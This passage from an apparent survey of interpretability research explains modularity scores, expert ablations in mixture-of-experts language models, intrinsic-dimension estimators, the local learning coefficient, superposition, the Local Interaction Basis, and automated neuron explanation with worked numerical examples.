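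This need not conflict with the lack of class-specific clusters in the ablation tests by Hod and colleagues, because parts of a network can specialise in one class without forming a cluster. The masks came from a direct search for class-specific weights, while the clustering methods used no class labels.

### When the modularity score fails

Q and its variants can miscount modules. Patil and colleagues grouped the units in each layer by which later units their connections lead to, and scored each grouping with a version of Q based on distances instead of similarities:

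M = Σᵢ (Aᵢᵢ − (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ)²)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of the total distance that lies between the units of group i and those of group j. A good grouping has small distances within groups and therefore a negative M.

If all the units form a single module, that module contains all of the distance, so M is 1 − 1² = 0 however similar the units are. If every unit is its own module, there is no distance within any module, so M is minus a sum of squares and can never be positive. This grouping can look good even when the connections are random. In one example, M was lowest with four inputs in four separate modules, although they clearly belonged together. If every unit connects to every later unit, all the distances are 0, and M is 0 for any number of modules.

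When Q uses similarities, as in the experiments by Lange and colleagues, putting every unit in its own module can never score above 0, so Q can't identify a layer in which every unit does something different.

Patil and colleagues added a test of whether two units are separable to handle these cases. If the units lead to o₁ and o₂ of the g later units, they should share o₁o₂/g of them by chance. For two units that each lead to five out of ten later units, that is 2.5. The test counts the two units as separable if they share fewer than this.

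### Modules in language models

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The experts are natural candidates for modules. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) scores an expert's specialisation by comparing the tokens it handles with the average for its layer, so an expert with no specialisation scores 0. Each expert gets one score for the tokens the router sends to it and another for the tokens its output makes more likely, which resembles the distinction between upstream and downstream similarity. Neither score measures whether the model depends on the expert.

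Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this by ablation in Command A+, a model with 128 experts that uses eight of them for each token. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favoured for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code or general reasoning, and recorded their hypotheses before removing any. A family counted as a module if removing it damaged performance on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged performance on any related subject at most a third as much as on its own.

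Removing the Arabic family raised the model's error on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token, so the model typically gave the correct token about a sixth of its former probability. The threshold based on random experts was 0.64 nats, and the largest increase for any other language was 0.43, for English. Arabic was the only family to pass once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Without that allowance, mathematics and Spanish also passed, Spanish by 0.002.

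The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. The family looked specific to mathematics when the measure was the probability that the model gave to correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on a general test. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 and 80 questions.

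*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer separation between individual neurons, using 46 tasks and six models. Removing the neurons most selective for a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Without these neurons, the models made grammatical errors but could still reason. Removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Language neurons were the most selective, so other domains were less cleanly separated. The results may differ from those for Command A+ because an expert contains many neurons, which may have different functions.

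In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), removing the neurons that ranked highest for code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.40% or less in all six models. Removing the same number of low-importance neurons lowered scores by at most five points. By contrast, removing the code experts from Command A+ had no detectable effect on one of the same tests. The neuron experiment tested each model only on tasks that matched the neurons removed, so it shows that the neurons are necessary for code but can't establish that they are specific to it. Some of the removed neurons were also shared with other subjects.

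A better control is to remove units that the same method selects for a different purpose. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) does this for experts linked to single facts. Removing the experts linked to the question being asked did much more damage than removing random ones, while removing those linked to a different question did only slightly more. So the method was not just finding experts that matter for every question.

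Some functional groups are very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes nine neurons, in seven layers, that help a model add the plural "-s". The paper tests whether such a group is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient when only the group and some always-active neurons remain. It then tests every subset of the nine, but only on prompts where the full group had passed both tests.

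The number of modules can still depend on the researcher's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the neurons of a small Qwen model into a preset number of groups. When that number is raised from 10 to 20, one large group that handles programming splits into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

### What functional tests and weight tests can establish

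A functional test can establish what a group of units does and whether the network needs it. Weights alone could not have shown which clusters in the image classifiers were important, or that two separate parts of one network both performed addition. But the result applies only to the inputs researchers try. On one set of texts, removing the Spanish experts from Command A+ seemed to damage only the model's Spanish, but on another set it also damaged its Arabic.

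A weight test can show that one module never influences another, whatever the input, if there are no connections between them. Patil and colleagues trained networks to classify two digits side by side, then removed as many units and connections as they could while keeping accuracy at 99% or more. In 33 of 36 trials, this left two modules with no connections between them. In those networks, no picture of the first digit could change the answer for the second. A low n-cut gives no such guarantee, because the few connections between modules may still carry the information that matters.

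## Measuring how many dimensions a network uses

A network that uses fewer dimensions should give people less to study. But "low-dimensional" can mean that a network's activations vary in few directions, that few combinations of its weights affect the output, or that many features share a small space. A network can be low-dimensional in one of these senses but not the others, so researchers measure them separately.

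### Counting dimensions by variance

If we run a network on many inputs and record one layer's activation vectors, we get a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the cloud spreads out most. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of activations varies together. The participation ratio converts them into an effective number of directions:

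PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

For a layer of four neurons with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. Three directions have variance, but one has most of it, so the effective number is lower than three. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly k.

The participation ratio is easy to compute, but it counts a direction with high variance even if later layers ignore it. It also overestimates the dimension of a curved set. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of cities listed by their positions in three-dimensional space. Latitude and longitude are enough to locate a city, so the intrinsic dimension is 2. But if the cities were spread evenly over the globe, all three eigenvalues would be equal and the participation ratio would be 3.

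### Counting dimensions by nearest neighbours

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) handles curved sets by using only small neighbourhoods, where a curved surface is almost flat. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies it to transformers. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest other point and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

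The ratio depends on the dimension d because the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. If the points are about equally dense throughout the neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The probability that μ is greater than x is then x⁻ᵈ. It follows that the average of ln μ is 1/d, so for N points:

d ≈ N / Σᵢ ln μᵢ

When points lie on a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest. On a surface it is about 1.41 times as far, and in 20 dimensions about 1.035 times.

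Noise can make this estimate too high. Points along a slightly fuzzy line look two-dimensional from close up, because their nearest neighbours lie in all directions. One remedy is to discard some points, so that the remaining neighbours are further apart than the width of the noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents an extension called Gride, which compares more distant neighbours and gives more stable estimates.

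Stretching can make the estimated dimension too low. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes a set of points that a network stretches by a large factor along one coordinate. With a limited number of points, the set then looks like a line, and its measured dimension is 1 regardless of its true dimension. If a later layer undoes the stretching, the measured dimension rises again, even though the layer has added nothing new.

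### How dimension changes across layers

In image networks, the measured dimension often rises in the early layers and then falls. Ansuini and colleagues reported this "hunchback" profile in 2019 and suggested that the early layers remove differences in brightness and contrast. *Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar profile in the visual cortex of rats. Of the four areas studied, the first, V1, had the lowest dimension and the third, LI, had the highest. The dimension fell again in the last area.

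That suggestion fits the stretching problem. If brightness accounts for most of the differences between images, it acts like the stretched coordinate and hides the others until the network removes it. Each layer of an ordinary image network computes its activations only from the previous layer's, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. The rise in the first half of the hunchback must therefore be at least partly an artefact of measurement. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* reports that the dimension fell steadily from the first layer to the last in image networks trained on artificial data.

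In language models, the intrinsic dimension of a single token's vector can show a real rise across layers, because attention adds information from the rest of the text to that vector. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) measured the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vector over 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia. It peaked in the middle layers of all the models, and peaked again near the end in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen.

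The peak is low compared with the width of the residual stream. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, so the activations used 1–3% of the available dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values between 5 and 38 in models with widths from 768 to 4,096.

The estimated dimensions are surprisingly similar across models of such different sizes, and the estimator may be part of the reason. When the true dimension is high and there are few points, even the nearest neighbours are far apart, and estimators of this kind tend to underestimate the dimension. The figures are therefore better for comparing layers than as exact counts.

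Dimension is also a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that in Llama models a lower dimension in the last layer went with better performance, but called it only a weak proxy for generalisation. GPT-2 Large had last-layer dimensions of 19 to 22 on four sets of MMLU exam questions, and its accuracy was 22–24%, no better than guessing among the four options.

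### Training in a random subspace

The activations of a network may have few dimensions even if the network needs many weights to produce them. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) introduced a way to estimate how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. Instead of training all D weights, it trains a shorter list z of d numbers and calculates the weights from them:

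θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. Training can move the weights only within a random d-dimensional slice of the full space. Researchers repeat the training with larger values of d until the network performs about as well as one trained normally, often defined as 90% of normal performance.

Suppose a network has three weights and works whenever they add up to 1. The solutions form a plane, which a random line will almost always cross, so d = 1 is enough. If the first two weights must also be equal, the solutions form a line. A random line will almost always miss it, but a random plane will cross it, so the network needs d = 2. In simple cases like these, d is the number of independent conditions the weights must satisfy. The 2018 paper's toy problem had ten conditions, and training succeeded once d reached 10.

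*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applied the method to networks that learn to solve equations from physics. Training in ten dimensions reached the same error as full training but took longer.

The result also depends on how well the training algorithm searches, because a random slice may contain a solution that training fails to find, as *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out. The estimate also changes with the learning rate and with how close the error must be to the original to count as success. The same paper found that pruning and retraining a network often achieved a low error with fewer adjustable numbers than random slices used. The random-subspace dimension is therefore not the smallest number of parameters a network needs. It also doesn't identify which weights matter, because each number in z changes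 almost every weight.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the weights around one trained solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it by the volume of nearby settings that work almost as well as the trained one. If V(ε) is the volume in which the loss (the network's error) rises by less than ε, then as ε becomes very small,

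V(ε) ≈ c × ε^LLC

where c is a constant. Some cases also have a logarithmic factor. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many ways to change the weights without changing the loss much. The table gives three examples with two weights, all with a minimum at zero.

| Loss | LLC | Changes that leave the loss at zero |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | None |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | Raising one weight and lowering the other equally |
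| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | Changing either weight alone |

If the loss rises as the square of the distance from the minimum in every direction, a network with d weights has an LLC of d/2. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error is halved.

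Unlike the n-cut, the LLC stays the same when the weights of a ReLU network are rescaled without changing its function, or under any other smooth and reversible change of coordinates.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w\*, they repeatedly took a small step that would lower the loss on a batch of data, added random noise, and pulled the weights slightly back towards w\*. This procedure, called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, visits a setting w with a probability roughly proportional to

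exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

where L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, β is 1/ln n, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is then

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

This formula counts directions because the noise spreads the samples further from w\* in gentle directions than in steep ones. When the loss is bowl-shaped and the pull is weak, the wider spread cancels the effect of the gentler slope, so each direction adds the same amount to the average loss, 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 per direction.

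Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks, whose true values are known mathematically, and found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They had no true values for ResNet18, an image classifier, but found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and improved accuracy on new images. These differences were not visible in the training loss, because it fell to zero in most runs.

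### What the coefficient detected during training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC stopped rising or falling, then looked for changes in the model.

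| Training steps | Changes in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Develops heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Develops heads that complete a circuit for continuing repeated text |

They found no notable change in the fifth and last stage. The LLC fell in the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler while part of a new circuit was forming, but they could not explain why.

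They also trained a small transformer to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The model first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them. Later, its LLC fell sharply as many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs.

These results show that the LLC can reveal when a network is changing, even if researchers don't know in advance what to look for. The LLC doesn't reveal what is changing, so Hoogland and colleagues had to find that out with other measurements. They did not establish that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model.

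It is less clear what the sampler measures for larger models. The pull γ must be weak enough for the samples to explore the region around the trained weights but, according to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), strong enough to keep them from reaching other solutions nearby. There is no standard setting. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which estimates the LLC for parts of a model, used a γ of 200. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used 1 or 5 for other models and varied the step size by a factor of 300 between experiments to keep the sampler stable.

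Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its usual size, so the sampled models no longer made the same predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the estimate depend only on the pull. When Ji and colleagues instead accepted only samples that preserved the predictions, the estimate was almost the same as one calculated from the curvature of the loss alone. Hoogland and colleagues had argued that the LLC detects more than curvature, because curvature did not reveal the stages in their straight-line model. Both findings may be correct for the samples each team used, but in a large model the standard estimate may not describe the trained network at all.

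Ji and colleagues also tested whether the LLC identifies the components that matter. Using interventions alone, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs, out of 144, that helps Pythia-1B close nested brackets. At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates tended to have larger effects when ablated, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

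A count of constrained directions is the closest measure to what the LLC is meant to measure. During training, this count followed changes in the ablation effects of components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly followed those inside it (0.09). The circuit's components became more important by acting more strongly in directions that already mattered, and counting directions can't detect that. Sharkey and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had successfully linked singular learning theory to interpreting networks. This experiment provides a link, but only for one model and one artificial task.

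### How many dimensions each feature gets

When features overlap, one can also ask what share of a dimension each of them has. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues calculated the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector that represents the feature and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others gets 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions along one axis get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. In the pentagon, the denominator is 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5, and the five together use exactly two dimensions.

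The average share is simpler to calculate when all features are equally important. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives it as N/‖W‖², where N is the number of dimensions and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For the pentagon this is again 2/5. The inverse, 2.5, is the number of features per dimension.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a network that lets equally important features overlap may still leave some out. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) observes that in trained toy models, the features' shares add up to nearly all the available dimensions. It proves that when the shares add up to all the dimensions, the features split into groups, each with its own subspace, and features in different groups don't interfere.

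Superposition in language models is still a hypothesis, and there is evidence against it from October 2026. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the formula requires a complete list of features, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers could use the directions from an SAE instead, but any feature missing from its dictionary would be left out of the denominator, so the formula would overstate how much space the remaining features have.

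### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues tried to use low dimension to find features. Their method replaces a layer's neurons with new coordinates that they hoped would be easier to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

The method starts at the last layer, where it applies only PCA, and works backwards. In each earlier layer, it takes two steps.

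1. Apply PCA to the activations, drop the directions with almost no variance, and rescale the others to equal variance.
2. Calculate how strongly each remaining direction affects the next layer's features, averaged over many inputs. Rotate the coordinates to line up with the strongest effects, drop the directions that have almost none, and scale the rest by their importance.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b, and the next layer uses only a + b. Both neurons affect the next layer, but after a change of coordinates to a + b and a − b, only a + b does. The method therefore drops a − b, even if it varies a lot and PCA alone would keep it.

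The researchers then drew a graph of how strongly features in adjacent layers affect one another and removed as many connections as they could without losing accuracy. They did the same with PCA for comparison.

The method worked best on small networks. Five transformers learned to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. In their middle layers, the PCA coordinates included about 14 directions with no apparent effect on the output, while the new coordinates included only three. The new coordinates needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three. They were no more likely than PCA to isolate the wave frequencies that these networks use for addition.

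On MLPs that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, the new coordinates needed fewer connections in every layer of all five networks. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 points. The method also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which confirms that the network uses it to tell animals from vehicles.

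The method did not make GPT-2 small easier to understand. The first four directions in a layer tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found nearly the same directions. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its weaker activations. Using either the method's directions or PCA's, the researchers could remove 80–95% of the connections with a moderate increase in error, and they found no modules in the graph.

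Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their assumption was wrong and that language models have more features than dimensions. Rotating the coordinates can't separate such features, because a space can't have more coordinates than dimensions. The failure is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. They had calculated the effects between layers from only 500 passages of text, but they doubted that more data would have helped enough.

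### Whether fewer dimensions are easier to understand

The pentagon shows that lower-dimensional activations are not always easier to understand. If the five features vary independently and by equal amounts, the pentagon has a participation ratio of 2, while a network that gives each feature its own neuron has a ratio of 5. The second network is easier to understand because each neuron has one meaning. If the features are so sparse that usually only one is active, most of the non-zero activations in both networks lie along five lines. TwoNN would then estimate a dimension of about 1 for both.

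A language model can have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 and still have thousands of features, because TwoNN estimates the number of independent ways the activations vary near a typical point. A different set of features may be active near another point, and the estimate doesn't add these sets together.

Conversely, a network could store 1,000 unrelated facts along 1,000 separate directions. Its activations would be high-dimensional, but a person could describe the network with a long list and check each entry separately, because no entry would depend on another.

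A low parameter count may be a better sign of simplicity. In the experiment by Csordás and colleagues, the network learned addition twice, which made it harder to understand. It should also have a higher LLC than a network that used the same weights for both sums. But a compact mechanism can still be hard to recognise. The networks that add modulo 113 need only a few directions, which represent waves of different frequencies, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

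## How one language model explains a neuron and another tests the explanation

A modularity score or a dimension count describes how a network is organised, but not what a neuron responds to. Finding that out means describing the neuron in words and then checking the description. Researchers first automated this for image networks. Network Dissection (2017) compared the parts of each image that activated a unit with regions that people had outlined and labelled, then gave the unit the label whose regions overlapped most with those parts. It was limited to a fixed list of labels.

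MILAN (2022) described units with short phrases instead. It chose the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions that activate the unit, as Atkinson and Feucht explain in *Automated Interpretability* (2024). This measure is high when a phrase fits those regions much better than it fits image regions in general, so "an object" would score badly.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI moved from images to text. They had one copy of GPT-4 describe each MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, then introduced a new test in which another copy predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone.

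### The procedure

The method has five steps for each neuron.

1. Run the subject model on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Pick the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. Show these to the explainer as a list of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron looks for.
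4. Give the simulator the description and some excerpts that the explainer has not seen, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The figures in the first two steps come from Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who reused OpenAI's code in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Atkinson and Feucht instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. Those numbers match a later version of the procedure for SAE features, which collects the 20 strongest excerpts but still shows the explainer only five.

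The simulator's predicted activation is the average of its possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a probability of 50% to "8" and 50% to "10", the predicted activation is 9. Calculating this average requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. To save time, Bills and colleagues designed a prompt that gets the predictions for a whole excerpt from one run of the simulator, instead of one run per token.

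### The correlation score

If a₁, a₂, … are the true activations and s₁, s₂, … are the simulated ones, the score is the Pearson correlation

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the excerpts before calculating r. Here is an example with five tokens.

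| Token | True activation | Simulated activation | Product of deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.84 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 32.24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.84 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.64 |

Both averages are 2.8. The products of the deviations add up to 50.8, and the squared deviations add up to 60.8 for the true activations and 54.8 for the simulated ones. The score is therefore 50.8/√(60.8 × 54.8), or about 0.88. It would have been 0.92 if the simulator had correctly predicted 0 for the second token, or 0.68 if it had instead wrongly predicted 0 for the fifth.

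Multiplying all the simulated activations by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. A description can therefore score 1 if the simulator uses it to predict the right pattern, even if every predicted value is too high. This is useful because a description such as "fires on words for doing things correctly" contains no information about the scale of the activations.

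### Which text to test on

The score depends on which excerpts the test uses. Random-only scoring uses only randomly sampled excerpts, so it measures how well the description works on ordinary text. But most neurons fire rarely. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and fires on about one token in 10,000. Five random excerpts contain only 320 tokens, so they would usually include no activation, and the correlation would be undefined.

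Top-and-random scoring mixes five random excerpts with five of the neuron's strongest. The strong excerpts ensure that there are activations to predict. The random ones penalise descriptions that are too broad, such as "names of people and places", because the simulator would predict activations where there are none. However, the strongest excerpts may show only one of a neuron's meanings. If they all mention Socrates, the description "mentions of Socrates" could score well even if the neuron also responds to Los Angeles.

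A simulator can also raise its score on a mixed sample by recognising which excerpts are strong, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. Chen tested this on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, which lists the five strongest excerpts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else gave an average score of 0.227. GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, averaged 0.160. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so these results don't show that it used this method. But a modest top-and-random score is weak evidence that a description identifies the right words.

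### The ablation score

To test whether a description's errors matter to the subject model, Bills and colleagues also ran GPT-2 XL with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and compared its predictions for the next token with the original predictions. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average. The ablation score is

1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the mean activation)

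They measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A description scores 1 if using the simulated activations leaves the predictions unchanged, 0 if it changes them as much as using the neuron's average activation does, and below 0 if it changes them more.

In the small car network, "fires when the photograph shows windows" correlates with neuron A's activations at 0.58. We can calculate a simple ablation score by using the change in the car score in place of the divergence. The description is wrong only for the photograph with windows but no wheels. There it gives A an activation of 1, which raises the car score from −1 to 1, so the average change over the four photographs is 0.5. Setting A to its average of 0.25 changes the car score by 0.75 on average. The ablation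 score is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.75, or about 0.33.

Ablation scoring needs extra runs of the subject model for every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. High scores alone could have meant that the explainer and simulator shared a code that predicted activations well but was meaningless to a human reader.

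### What OpenAI found in 2023

Most of the explanations were poor. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.15 on average and human-written ones scored 0.18, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), lecture slides from National Taiwan University. The low human score suggests that GPT-4's ability to explain neurons was only part of the problem. Many neurons may have had no short description, or the simulator may have been unable to use a good one.

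OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, although most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-tested the explanations and found serious errors even in those with the highest scores.

The slides also show how the explainer failed. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", and this explanation scored 0.14. A person noticed that the neuron fired after a spelling mistake earlier in the text. GPT-4 described another neuron as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, but it fired where a pattern broke. In both cases the explainer listed the kinds of words at the high activations and missed the cause, which was in the context.

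To find out how much a neuron's behaviour depends on context, the researchers built a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token and used it to predict activations without any description. If the table predicts a neuron well, that neuron responds mainly to the current token. The researchers also had GPT-4 describe the tokens with the highest averages. Comparing the table with the ordinary explanations helped them find less obvious neurons, including one for similes.

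Explanation scores fell from the early layers to the later ones. They also fell sharply as the subject model grew, and OpenAI suggested that this might be because later layers are harder to explain. Explanations improved slowly as the explainer model grew. Larger simulators also made better predictions, though still worse than people's.

In Chen's experiment, scores varied with the simulator even when the explanations and excerpts stayed the same. On the 400 neurons, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.125 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160. Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, averaged 0.197. Most of its lead over GPT-4 came from separating active excerpts from inactive ones. Jev's average dropped to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled between neurons, so it was using the explanations.

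OpenAI later found an error in its data. It had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different non-linear function from the original, according to its notes on the released code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. In GPT-2 small, this changed activations by a median of 0.009, and one in a thousand by more than 0.17. The model behaved almost identically, so the error probably doesn't explain the low scores.

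### Revising explanations and searching for better directions

One way to improve an explanation is to look for cases where it fails. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, ran the subject model on them, and gave GPT-4 the resulting activations to revise the explanation. In one case, GPT-4's first explanation was that a neuron responded to the word "all". New sentences containing "all" did not activate it strongly, and GPT-4 revised the explanation to "not all". The mistake could not have been found from the five excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly, because they contained no examples of "all" without "not". OpenAI reported that revision raised the scores.

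The researchers also changed what they were explaining. If features don't line up with neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, some other direction in a layer's activation space may be easier to describe. They started from a random direction and repeated two steps:

1. Explain the direction and simulate its activations, exactly as for a neuron.
2. Keep the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction to raise their correlation with its true activations.

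The second step is possible because a direction's activation is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The correlation therefore changes smoothly with the weights, and its gradient shows how to adjust them.

In layer 10, the directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht note that the directions' average is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the search adjusted them to fit their descriptions, while the neurons stayed fixed. The result shows that layer 10 contains directions that a short sentence can describe well, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them or that a complete set of such directions would account for what the layer does.

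### Simpler prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that the original prompt made the explainer's task too hard. It put a number after every token, which broke up the text, and it was about 2,300 tokens long. They tried four simpler formats. The best one showed each excerpt as normal text, followed by a list of the tokens with activations in the top tenth. This prompt used fewer than 1,000 tokens.

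| | GPT-3.5, original prompt | GPT-3.5, simpler prompt | GPT-4, original prompt | GPT-4, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on random neurons | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| Score on neurons already known to be explainable | 0.242 | 0.293 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Human rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 4.31 | 4.37 | 4.40 |

GPT-3.5 improved on every measure, but the small differences for GPT-4 could be due to chance. The better format therefore narrowed the gap between the two models without clearly improving the best results. Five of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They rated only neurons whose original explanations had scored above 0.35, so the high ratings don't apply to typical neurons.

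### Many attempts and specialised models

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, made a larger gain by writing many descriptions and keeping the best. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so the team described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

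Descriptions of the same neuron varied widely in quality. One neuron fired on text that included capital letters, a Russian sentence and an Italian one. Three of the explainer's five attempts mentioned technical terms, official documents or stability, and none scored above 0.08. A fourth mentioned capital letters and scored 0.28. The fifth, "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'…", scored 0.86. Averaging the five scores would have made the neuron look very hard to explain.

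Scoring every description with a large simulator would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a small one by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the activations directly from a description and a text. They then generated 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini, selected the best for each neuron, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those. The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 descriptions per neuron to match the fine-tuned model's best of 50. For the full database, they used the best of 25 descriptions from the fine-tuned model, at about $0.046 per neuron.

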